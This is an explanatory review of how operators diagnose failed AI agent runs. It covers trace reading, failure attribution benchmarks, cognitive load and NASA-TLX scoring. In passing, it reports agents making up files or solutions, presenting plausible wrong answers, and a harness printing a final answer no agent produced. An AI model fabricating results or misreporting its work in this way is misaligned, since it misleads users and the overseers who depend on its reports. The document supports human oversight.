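# Explaining Why AI Agents Fail and Reducing the Work of Diagnosis

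## Agent failures and the work of diagnosing them

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Many current agents run on a large language model, which generates text in reply to text. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides such an agent into three components: the language model, a set of tools (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), and an ordinary program that connects the two. The connecting program sends the model a prompt, calls the tool needed for the action named in the model's reply, and adds the tool's output to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

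The record of these cycles is the agent's trace, also called a log or trajectory. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines it as a sequence of triples, each made up of a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), an action and the action's result. When an agent fails, somebody usually has to do the diagnosis, which means working out from the trace where the run went wrong and why. The operator is the person who must notice, diagnose or correct the failure, and may be the agent's developer, its user or a supervisor.

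### A failed run

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested a team of five agents called Magentic-One on questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. One question asked how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. A person could sort the team's batting table for that season by walks and read the answer, 519, from the top row.

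In Magentic-One, an agent called the Orchestrator plans the work and instructs the other four. The Web Surfer operates a browser, and the other three write code, run it and read files. On this question, the Web Surfer reached the right page, but the Orchestrator told it to identify the player with the most walks and report his at bats in a single step, without mentioning that it should sort the table. The Web Surfer misread the table. The agents also tended to fall back on the statistics of a famous player from the 1977 team. After 71 messages, they returned a wrong number.

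The wrong number is the symptom, the point at which the failure became visible, and it was visible only because GAIA comes with an answer key. A baseball fan who asked the team the same question would have received a plausible figure and might well have believed it.

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and it is harder to identify. The vague instruction came before the more obvious error, the misread table, and a better instruction might have prevented the misreading. Epperson and colleagues gave eight people a tool for editing the agents' earlier messages and rerunning the team from there. Each person worked on this run or on one other failed run. Only two of the eight got the agents to produce a right answer, and one of them did it by telling the agents to sort a table before returning results. If that change reliably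 fixes the run, the vague instruction is the decisive error and the misread table is its consequence. One successful rerun doesn't prove this, because a language model can reply differently to the same prompt and the success may have been luck. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the decisive error and names the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution".

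### How runs go wrong

An agent's decisive error often occurs well before the first visible symptom. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. A language model drafted the labels and two people checked every one. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, while the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

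In one of these runs, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent continued as if it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to add its files to the repository. An operator who starts from that message has to read back through about twenty steps that look normal.

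Zhao and colleagues also sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them:

| Group | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
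| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, badly executed | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | An external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

So in more than half of the runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the error. The misread batting table belongs in this group. The vague instruction doesn't clearly fit any row, because Zhao and colleagues studied agents working alone, not agents instructing each other.

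Teams of agents show a similar pattern. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams answering questions. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked its annotations against human judgement, so the exact shares could change. A text search, which needed no annotation, found a different kind of failure in 25 of 58 Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter had cut off the Orchestrator, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

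### How much there is to read

The log of the Yankees run contains 6,368 words, which would take nearly half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Some of the text is program output, which takes longer to read. In an earlier part of their study, Epperson and colleagues gave six people 15 minutes with each failed run. The participants spent about 10 of those minutes reading before they began trying changes.

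Coding agents leave far larger records. Bouzenia and Pradel counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, in 40 runs from each of three agents. The mean was 23,000 tokens per run for AutoCodeRover, 220,000 for RepairAgent and 1.2 million for OpenHands. These figures overstate what a person must read, because they count the whole prompt at every cycle and each prompt tends to repeat much of the previous one. OpenHands averaged 29 cycles per run, or about 41,000 tokens per cycle, most of them presumably repeated. The repetition still makes a raw log harder for the operator to read, because the few new lines sit among thousands of familiar ones.

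Runs have also become longer. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Most said they needed an hour or two, sometimes more, to make sense of a finished run.

### Three stages of diagnosis

Three groups of researchers interviewed practitioners about diagnosing agent failures before building tools to make it easier. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners at one company, two of whom were experts in other fields with little knowledge of AI. Samples this small can show what kinds of difficulty exist, but not reliably how common each one is. Sheng and colleagues found that their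 interviewees went through three stages.

The first stage is gaining an overview, in which practitioners read the log to reconstruct what the agents were trying to do and whether the order of work made sense. One, who had built a system for analysing stocks, began by checking that the agents had gathered the news, looked up past prices and combined the two, in that order. All eight interviewees described this stage as mentally demanding. A log lists events in chronological order but does not show how they fit together, so some interviewees took notes and rebuilt the agents' plan by hand. Some also had to infer whether each action matched the plan, because the log did not record this.

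Suh and colleagues point out that asking a language model for a summary works best when the operator already knows what to ask. Someone returning to a long unattended run doesn't yet know which decisions mattered or which lines of work the agent dropped. A summary can also leave out what the operator needs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions and missed errors in them, but that summarising groups of steps could hide execution errors.

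The operator next has to locate the failure, which is difficult because the relevant messages may be far apart and the first error in the log may be harmless. One of Sheng and colleagues' interviewees noted that a later action can make up for an earlier one that failed. Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this in coding runs, where 71% of the successful ones had recovered from at least one error. An operator therefore has to follow each error forward to see whether it did any damage. The log may also continue past the point where things went wrong. An interviewee in the XAgen study complained that agents keep going "even though nothing went right".

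The last stage is interpreting the failure in context, or working out how it came about and what would repair it. Sheng and colleagues' interviewees distinguished actions the agent should never have attempted from sensible actions it carried out badly. The two can look alike in a log but need different repairs. Testing a repair then takes more time. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed had to restart the whole run after each change, wait for it to reach the point of failure, and hope the same error would occur again. One practitioner in the XAgen interviews sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix.

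Many people don't go through all of this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who said that in practice they oversee agents with spot checks and rules of thumb and rarely do full reviews.

### Developers, users and supervisors

How far an operator can take a diagnosis depends on what they can see and change. A developer can usually read the entire log and change the prompts, tools, model or code. But this access is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how the agent works. The tool that Epperson and colleagues tested let people edit both the agents' messages and their settings, but no participant changed the settings. They seemed worried about breaking agents they didn't understand.

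End users have less information for diagnosing failures. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people screen recordings of web agents that had failed at everyday tasks such as searching for flights, along with the list of steps the agents had followed. Participants could rewrite only that list. Each spent about 15 minutes, roughly half of the working time, trying to find out what had gone wrong, and they often remained unsure. When a click had no effect, they could not tell from the recording whether the agent had clicked in the wrong place or the website was faulty. Their rewritten steps raised the agents' success rate by only about 5 percentage points. All six used language models every day, so less experienced users would probably have found the task even harder.

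Supervisors watch an agent while it is still running, so they may be able to pause it, redirect it or refuse an action, preventing harm that a later diagnosis could only explain. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated real-time monitoring as a separate job from planning the work with the agent beforehand. The 12 experienced users of coding agents in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) wanted to step in at a particular point and keep the good work done so far, but they had trouble telling from the trace what had failed. Supervisors are at a particular disadvantage because the symptom may not have appeared yet. Someone watching the website run at step 10 would have seen no error message.

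These roles overlap. A programmer who uses a coding agent is a developer of the software and an end user of the agent, and becomes its supervisor by watching it work.

### When it went wrong and why the agent acted so

An operator may want an explanation of when a run went wrong or why the agent acted as it did. The answer to the first question is a step in the trace, and the operator can test it, at least in principle, by correcting that step and running the agent again. The trace gives much weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did.

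In the website run, both the failed step and its cause are fairly clear. The run went wrong at step 2 because the agent treated a command that printed nothing as one that had worked. The cause is harder to determine in the Yankees run, even if the operator has found the message in which the agents settled on the famous player. The Web Surfer may have seen only part of the table. The player's name may have been so common in the model's training data that it came up regardless of the table, or the compound instruction may have been too much to handle at once. Each explanation calls for a different repair. The agent's written thoughts may support one of them, but those thoughts are also generated text and may not reflect what produced the action.

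*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) borrows medicine's distinction between symptoms, which can be observed directly, and signs, which generally take an instrument or expert knowledge to detect. It treats diagnosis as a cycle of forming hypotheses and gathering evidence for or against them. Operators can often learn much about when an agent failed by reading the record of a run and rerunning it, but explaining why it failed is more likely to require signs.

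### What a user study is

To find out whether an explanation or a tool helps, researchers run user studies in which people diagnose failures. They record how many failures people diagnose correctly, how long they take and how demanding they find the work (often with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX). Each set-up that participants work with is called a condition. Researchers compare the new tool with a baseline condition, and a weak baseline makes the tool look better than it is. Epperson and colleagues used a cut-down version of their own tool as the baseline, while the XAgen study used raw logs together with a commercial monitoring dashboard. In a within-participants study, everyone works in every condition, so researchers can compare each person's results across conditions. This suits small samples, but people carry over what they learned in the first condition to the second, so researchers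 vary the order from person to person, which is called counterbalancing. In a between-participants study, each person works in only one condition. Hutter and Pradel, for example, compared people who used their debugger with others who read raw logs. This design avoids carry-over, but one group may contain people who are better at debugging. Their study had only 12 participants in all, so one or two strong ones could shift the result.

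## Cognitive load and how it is measured

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. It holds so little that someone reading a long trace keeps forgetting earlier steps. A tool or an explanation can reduce or increase how much the reader has to keep in mind, and the measures researchers use to tell which it does don't always agree.

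### The limits of working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. The digits 007, for example, are one chunk to anyone who knows James Bond. The limit varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people recall around eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse what they had seen recalled about three chunks. New information fades in less than 20 seconds in realistic conditions, according to *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* (Leppink and van den Heuvel, 2015).

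These limits apply to unfamiliar information. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the word "characteristics" as an example. A fluent reader of English recognises it as a single element, while someone still learning the alphabet has to process many separate squiggles. The complexity of information therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows.

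The failed run about the 1977 Yankees shows how quickly reading a trace uses up this capacity. To notice that the Web Surfer misread the batting table, a reader has to keep in mind the original question, the Orchestrator's instruction, what the web page showed and the number the Web Surfer returned. Each makes sense only in relation to the others, a property that Sweller and colleagues call element interactivity. A developer who has read dozens of Magentic-One logs may recognise the question and the instruction as one familiar pattern, which leaves more capacity for the table.

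### Three kinds of load

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some ways of teaching overwhelm students. The theory classifies load by its source.

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the person already knows. In trace reading, it is the difficulty of the fault. A misspelled file name that produces an error message on the next line involves few elements. The website run was much harder because the reader had to connect a command that printed nothing at step 2 with an error message at step 23, and had to know what the command should have done. A better display can't remove this difficulty, because intrinsic load changes only if the task changes or the person learns more.

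Extraneous load comes from how material is presented and what the procedure makes people do. Leppink and van den Heuvel give the example of scrolling back and forth on a web page, which forces people to take in new information while remembering something from another part of the page. Readers of traces do this constantly. A participant in the user study by Sheng and colleagues said that comparing plans with the operations that followed took "constant back-and-forth scrolling" and that the resulting checks were often inaccurate. Taking notes and matching messages that are far apart add the same kind of load.

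Germane load is the effort that goes into learning. For an operator, this means learning how the agent behaves, for instance that the Orchestrator tends to pack several operations into one instruction. That knowledge also helps with later failures. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated germane load as a third kind of load that replaced extraneous load when teaching improved. On that account, removing extraneous load would leave the total unchanged, but many experiments found that the total fell. Sweller and colleagues now define germane load as the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic difficulty of the material, so it no longer adds to the total.

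### Whether the three can be measured apart

Researchers have tried to measure intrinsic, extraneous and germane load with questionnaires, and Leppink and van den Heuvel review the results. Early questionnaires asked only one question about some of these kinds of load, which made the answers imprecise. A later one asked several questions about each. Four studies that used it supported the division into three kinds, but two follow-up studies found no further evidence for germane load. One interpretation is that the questions about germane load measured people's own judgement of how much they had learned. Leppink and van den Heuvel recommend measuring only intrinsic and extraneous load.

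The wording of the questions makes this interpretation plausible. One of the germane items in the questionnaire that *Better together?* used begins "This activity really enhanced my knowledge and understanding", and an operator who had just accepted a false explanation of a failure could sincerely agree with it. The answers to the five germane items were highly consistent (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency), but consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring cognitive load* points out that answers to such items did not correlate with performance in earlier studies.

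The dispute isn't settled. *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load* tested another questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions that people tend to answer similarly. The results favoured three related kinds of load.

Studies of trace reading can avoid much of the problem by having two equally skilled groups diagnose the same fault with different displays. The intrinsic difficulty is then the same for both groups, so a difference in total load probably comes from the display. This comparison works only if both groups do the same amount of thinking, and a convenient display may lead people to do less.

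### How an explanation can add load

Suppose a tool adds a paragraph to the website run stating that the command at step 2 failed. The operator no longer has to search through twenty normal-looking steps, so extraneous load falls. But the operator now has to read the paragraph, find step 2 and decide whether the paragraph is right. If the paragraph and the trace are in separate windows, the operator has to do some of the scrolling again to check one against the other. For an operator who had already found step 2, the paragraph only adds more text to read.

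Cognitive load researchers call this last problem the redundancy effect. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a study in which 54 people solved mysteries by asking a chatbot for files of clues, one at a time, and then answered who had caused an incident, how and when. This task is fairly similar to looking for the cause of a failure in a trace. One version of the chatbot repeated each request, added a summary to each file and kept inviting the person to take the next step. People rated their workload at an average of 314 out of 600 with this version, compared with 277 with a plainer one. The study doesn't show how much of the increase came from the summaries alone.

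Whether an explanation is redundant also depends on the reader. A newcomer to Magentic-One may need an account of how the Orchestrator delegates work, but its developer already knows this and would have to skip it. Sweller and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. They describe many teaching experiments in which help that is useful to beginners stops helping as they learn more, and can eventually do harm. A tool that reduces load for students in a user study may therefore do little for experienced developers, or even slow them down.

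An explanation can also remove effort that would have helped people learn. Sweller and colleagues cite experiments in which students learned more from studying worked solutions when the mathematics was complex, but more from producing the answer themselves when it was simple. If the same holds for traces, ready-made explanations are most useful for complicated faults, and developers may do better to work out simple ones themselves. However, the experiments concerned school mathematics, and developers usually diagnose faults to fix them rather than to learn.

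Explanations given as speech or video add extraneous load because people have to remember what has already gone by. The screen recordings that Liu and colleagues gave their participants had this drawback, whereas people can reread a written trace. Letting people pause a recording or dividing it into segments helps, at least for beginners.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The standard way to measure how demanding a task feels is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. They designed it for aviation, but Kuo and colleagues report that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. It measures workload, which *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) defines as the burden on a person of meeting a task's requirements. This concept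 comes from engineering and applied psychology rather than from Sweller's theory. A TLX score therefore doesn't show whether a task was demanding because the fault was difficult or because the display was poor.

After finishing a task, participants rate it on six scales from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, which NASA set out in a manual, they also say which scales mattered most. They see all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. An operator who has just diagnosed a failed run might answer as follows:

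| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
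| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The overall score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the weights, 990/15 = 66. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the ratings, a version called Raw TLX, which here gives 310/6 = 51.7. The two scores differ by about 14 points because the unweighted average counts physical demand, which this operator considered irrelevant, as much as mental demand.

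The performance scale is easy to misread because a high rating means a poor result. NASA warns in its instructions that this order has confused some people. If the operator had thought higher was better and marked 60 instead of 40, the weighted score would have risen to 68.7.

### Why raw scores from different studies can't be compared

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart found 29 studies that compared Raw TLX with the weighted version. Raw TLX was better at detecting differences between tasks in some, worse in others and equally good in the rest, so Hart concluded that either version seems acceptable. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) used the questionnaire to measure the workload of filling it in. With the weighting procedure, people took a median of 156 seconds and reported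 a median frustration of 70, compared with 81 seconds and 40 without it. Only 20 people finished the study, so these figures are rough.

Weighting does change the level of the scores. The seven people in that study who completed the original procedure averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without for the same task, nearly the same gap as in the example above.

Some researchers also drop scales, commonly physical demand, since reading a log involves little more than moving a mouse. Without it, the operator's unweighted average becomes 60. Others add up the ratings instead of averaging them. The same answers could appear in four papers as 66, 51.7, 60 and 310, and a reader who compared the first three might conclude that one tool was more tiring than another, although only the scoring method differed. Comparisons within a study still work if the researchers score every condition the same way.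 Hart accepts that changing the scales can suit a particular task, but points out that it creates a new questionnaire whose validity has to be established.

Scores can differ between studies even when the scoring method is the same. Hart notes that people's ratings of a task depend on what they did just before it, and that they tend to fit the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. The same log may seem exhausting after an easy one but ordinary after a harder one. For this reason, Hart thought researchers were a long way from finding a general "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Some researchers use one anyway. A study of nine physicians, summarised in *Sample records for workload assessment task*, treated scores of about 50 or more as a warning sign because such scores had been linked to reduced performance in other industries. The operator's unweighted score would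 be just above that threshold, and the weighted score would be well above it.

NASA-TLX also relies on memory. One rating at the end of a 20-minute session doesn't show whether the hard part was getting an overview, finding the error or interpreting it. NASA's manual suggests replaying a recording of the session and stopping after each segment to collect ratings. In two flight and control simulations, ratings collected this way correlated highly with ratings given during the task.

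The HRI Scale Database assesses questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. Its expert reviewers found that the original NASA-TLX document reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025). Other researchers have since evaluated the questionnaire's reliability independently.

### A single question about effort

Fred Paas introduced a much shorter measure in 1992. People rate how much mental effort they invested on a scale from 1 to 9. Sweller and colleagues, including Paas, consider it to be as valid and reliable as physiological measures and more sensitive to small differences. It gives only an overall figure, so it can't show whether the effort went into understanding the fault or reading the display.

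The question takes only a few seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it several times during a diagnosis. In studies that compared the two approaches, a single rating at the end was always higher than the average of ratings given along the way, possibly because people were tired by then. The wording probably affects ratings too. Some researchers ask how difficult the task was instead of how much effort people put in. Someone who gives up on a baffling trace after two minutes could truthfully report high difficulty and low effort.

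### Time and secondary tasks

Completion time is easy to record and doesn't depend on self-reports. In learning experiments, people tend to work faster and more accurately when the method spares them unnecessary searching. But in a debugging study, time also depends on how fast people read, how long reruns take and how careful people are. Someone who accepts the first plausible cause will finish quickly even with a poor tool. High accuracy can also hide load, because people may keep their error rate low by working harder.

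A secondary task measures load more directly. While reading the trace, participants might have to press a key whenever they hear a tone. If the trace is taking up most of their attention, they respond more slowly or miss the tone. Their response times can show which parts of the diagnosis were demanding, including moments they would not remember afterwards. But the tones can themselves increase the workload, as Kuo and colleagues note. They may also interrupt an operator who is trying to hold four parts of a trace in mind, which is what the researchers want to observe.

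### Eyes and heart

An eye tracker records fixations, periods when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. Leppink and van den Heuvel report that under higher load, fixations last longer and saccades become fewer and shorter. Gaze data also show which steps of a trace a person looked at, which no questionnaire can do reliably. But a long fixation could mean the person is reasoning about a difficult fault or struggling with a badly formatted line. A person can also look at a step without understanding it.

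Pupils widen with mental effort, usually by a small amount. They respond much more strongly to light, so switching from a dark terminal window to a white web page can hide the effect. According to Leppink and van den Heuvel, the relation between pupil size and load may also vary with age, which would make it harder to compare participants.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall under mental strain. It also changes with breathing, movement and anxiety. Researchers usually calculate it over a stretch of recording, often several minutes, so it is better for comparing whole sessions than for finding the step of a trace that caused difficulty.

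Such signals can track load continuously without interrupting anyone. Giolando and Adams (2025) used wearable sensors to predict, more than 30 seconds ahead, the workload of people operating robots remotely, so that a robot could respond before its operator became overloaded. But the equipment is a considerable burden for most debugging studies. Kuo and colleagues also note that researchers haven't agreed on which signals are most reliable.

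### What a low rating can mean

These measures often disagree, sometimes for good reason. Hart gives two examples from workload research. People may perform well on a difficult task only under unacceptable strain, which shows up in their ratings but not in their results. People monitoring a system where almost nothing happens can also report very high workload, because staying alert through boredom is hard work. The same could well be true of people supervising agents that rarely fail.

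A low rating is harder to interpret than a high one, because it can mean either that the tool supported the person well or that the person did hardly any checking. Suppose two people diagnose the website run with a new tool and both report a TLX score of 30. One follows a link to step 2, sees that the command failed and confirms that every later file is in the wrong folder. The other reads a fluent but wrong summary that attributes the failure to the error message at step 23, and stops there.

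The performance scale can make this worse, because it records how successful people believe they were. If a wrong explanation had completely convinced the operator in the worked example, they might have rated their performance 0 instead of 40. The overall score would then have fallen from 66 to 60.7, even though the operator did just as much work and the diagnosis was no better. Sheng and colleagues' participants reported lower workload and higher confidence with DiLLS, but the study had no answer key for the diagnoses, so these ratings can't show whether people were right. To tell whether low workload reflects good support or little checking, researchers need to know whether each diagnosis was correct and which parts of the trace the person examined.

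Higher load can be a good sign. Leppink and van den Heuvel describe an experiment in which some medical students listed the findings they would expect under several competing diagnoses before examining a patient. Others took a conventional examination that tested separate skills. The students who made lists reported somewhat higher intrinsic load and reasoned better about the diagnosis. A debugging tool that asked people to consider a second possible cause might likewise raise workload ratings and produce better answers.

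### Predicting ratings with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict unweighted NASA-TLX ratings before anyone attempts a task. They recruited 162 people and gave a third of them the mysteries described above. The others either drafted emails or bought items from a mock online shop. Everyone completed three versions of their task: a baseline, one with added intrinsic load (such as more details to extract for an email) and one with added extraneous load (such as hiding product names until the cursor was over them).

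The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same tasks under four sets of instructions. The model either estimated human workload as an AI or imagined being a human, and it either read the materials or carried out the task before giving its ratings. Its ratings matched people's best when it imagined being a human and carried out the task. The correlation was highest for the mysteries, at 0.834, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell in perfect proportion.

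That figure is less impressive than it looks. Kuo and colleagues calculated each correlation from 54 pairs of averages, which included all six scales. A model can get part of the way by knowing that desk work is more mental than physical, without knowing much about the particular task. Correlation also ignores the size of the ratings. The average totals, out of 600, were often far apart:

| Task | Version | People | Simulated users | Difference |
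|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Baseline | 287.9 | 57.2 | −230.7 |
| | More intrinsic load | 317.6 | 92.2 | −225.4 |
| | More extraneous load | 308.4 | 111.5 | −196.9 |
| Online shop | Baseline | 121.7 | 118.8 | −2.9 |
| | More intrinsic load | 158.4 | 184.7 | +26.3 |
| | More extraneous load | 200.7 | 150.3 | −50.4 |
| Mystery | Baseline | 276.5 | 102.2 | −174.3 |
| | More intrinsic load | 344.9 | 137.9 | −207.0 |
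| | More extraneous load | 314.4 | 133.2 | −181.2 |

So the task with the highest correlation also had errors of 174 to 207 points. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors substantially by fitting a straight line that converted simulated ratings into human ones. They appear to have fitted and tested the line on the same ratings, so the reduction doesn't show how well the line would work for a new task.

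The more serious problem for anyone designing a trace viewer is that the simulated users sometimes got the order wrong. People found the shop with the poor layout more demanding than the shop with extra rules, while the simulated users found the opposite and didn't mention the hidden product names in their written reasons. The simulated users also reversed the order for the emails, although the difference between people's ratings there was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 reversed it as well when Kuo and colleagues repeated the email experiment with them. Some people did agree with the simulated order, including 11 of the 54 shoppers and 16 of the 54 email writers.

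The simulated users did consistently rate both harder versions above the baseline. Kuo and colleagues therefore suggest using them to compare a design with its earlier version before testing it with participants, but advise caution when comparing two different changes. For example, a developer could use them to check whether adding a summary panel to a log viewer makes it more tiring to use, but they would be a poor guide to whether the panel is less tiring than a timeline.

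## Finding the step where a failure began

Operators reading a trace spend much of their effort searching, so a program that pointed to the faulty step could save them a lot of work. This task is called failure attribution, and since 2025 researchers have built several benchmarks and many methods for it. They don't all define the faulty step the same way, and the definition affects both the scores and the repair a developer would try.

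### Two definitions of the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When benchmark, write a run as a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), with one agent acting at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps change in response, gives a new run, τ′. The mistake is decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success, that is, if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. Several mistakes in a run may pass this test, so the goal is to find the earliest one.

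Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. This is the smallest t for which every way the system could continue, given the run up to and including step t, ends in failure.

The two definitions can name different steps. Suppose a team of agents has to email a customer this year's price for a boiler:

1. The planner asks the searcher for this year's price list.
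2. The searcher opens last year's list by mistake.
3. The writer drafts an email with last year's price.
4. The checker, whose job includes comparing dates, approves the draft.
5. The mail program sends it automatically.

Correcting step 2 would have rescued the run, so the searcher is at fault under the first definition. But the checker could still have noticed the old date. Failure became certain only when the checker approved the draft at step 4, so the checker is at fault under the second definition. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a verifier overlooks an invented fact, and they blame the verifier. A developer could reasonably repair either agent, but an attribution method that answered "step 2" would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

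Both definitions leave room for judgement. The first requires somebody to decide which actions were mistakes. The boiler planner could have told the searcher to check the date, and the Orchestrator in the Yankees run could have told the Web Surfer to sort the table. It isn't obvious whether either omission was an error. The first also depends on how well the agents act after the correction. If they make no further mistakes, correcting almost any error rescues the run, even one they had already recovered from. The second definition is hard to apply literally because a language model could in principle notice its error at any later step. Chen and colleagues therefore ask which agent was responsible for catching the mistake.

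If the agents do make further mistakes, correcting any one step may not be enough to rescue the run. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short program. At step 8 a web agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the Orchestrator passed them on, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped, but not enough, so *DCFA* attributes the failure to step 12.

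In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) blame the earliest failure from which the agents did not recover, so they can choose a different step than other annotators did for the same log. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When annotators blamed an early failure that the Orchestrator later worked around by switching from the Web Surfer to the agent that reads files. Barke and colleagues blame a later step, where an agent made up a file or its location.

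### How people label failed runs

Methods need labelled runs to test them on, and producing the labels takes about as long as any other diagnosis. There are four main collections:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Where they come from | Who or what labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 | 126 automatically assembled teams (one run each) and Magentic-One (58 runs) | Three experts |
| TracerTraj (2025) | Over 2,000 | Six multi-agent systems doing coding, mathematics and general tasks | A program that altered and reran them |
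| AgentRx (2026) | 170 | Customer service, cloud incidents, Magentic-One and others | Three annotators |
| TraceElephant (2026) | 220 | Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent | Three experts |

For Who&When, three experts each labelled a third of the logs and marked the labels they doubted (15% to 30%, depending on the expert). They discussed the doubtful logs until they agreed, then checked a share of each other's work. This took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per log. They spent some of that time visiting the web pages the agents had visited, to find out whether the page lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run.

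Even experts often disagree about the step where a failure began. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper also describes dividing the traces among the annotators, so it isn't clear how many had more than one annotator. Barke and colleagues report a higher score, 0.89, from 30 runs that three people labelled independently. They present it as evidence that their nine categories of failure are well defined, so it may not measure agreement on the step.

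An attribution method is therefore scored against a label that other experts might have put on a different step. Some of its "wrong" answers are probably defensible, and no method can be expected to reach 100%. The benchmarks also overlap, since Barke and colleagues took 54 of their 170 runs from Who&When. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two independent benchmarks.

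### Asking a model to read the log

The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask it where the run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of this with GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** The model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model sees the log one step at a time and decides whether the latest step contains the mistake. It stops at the first "yes".
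- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until only one step is left.

Having the model read the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent responsible. The model named the right agent in 51% to 55% of logs, depending on the type of log and on whether it also had the correct answer to the original question. But it was poor at finding the step. On the short logs from automatically assembled teams, it named the right step in about 13% of cases, compared with 19% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models having difficulty retrieving one detail from a long text.

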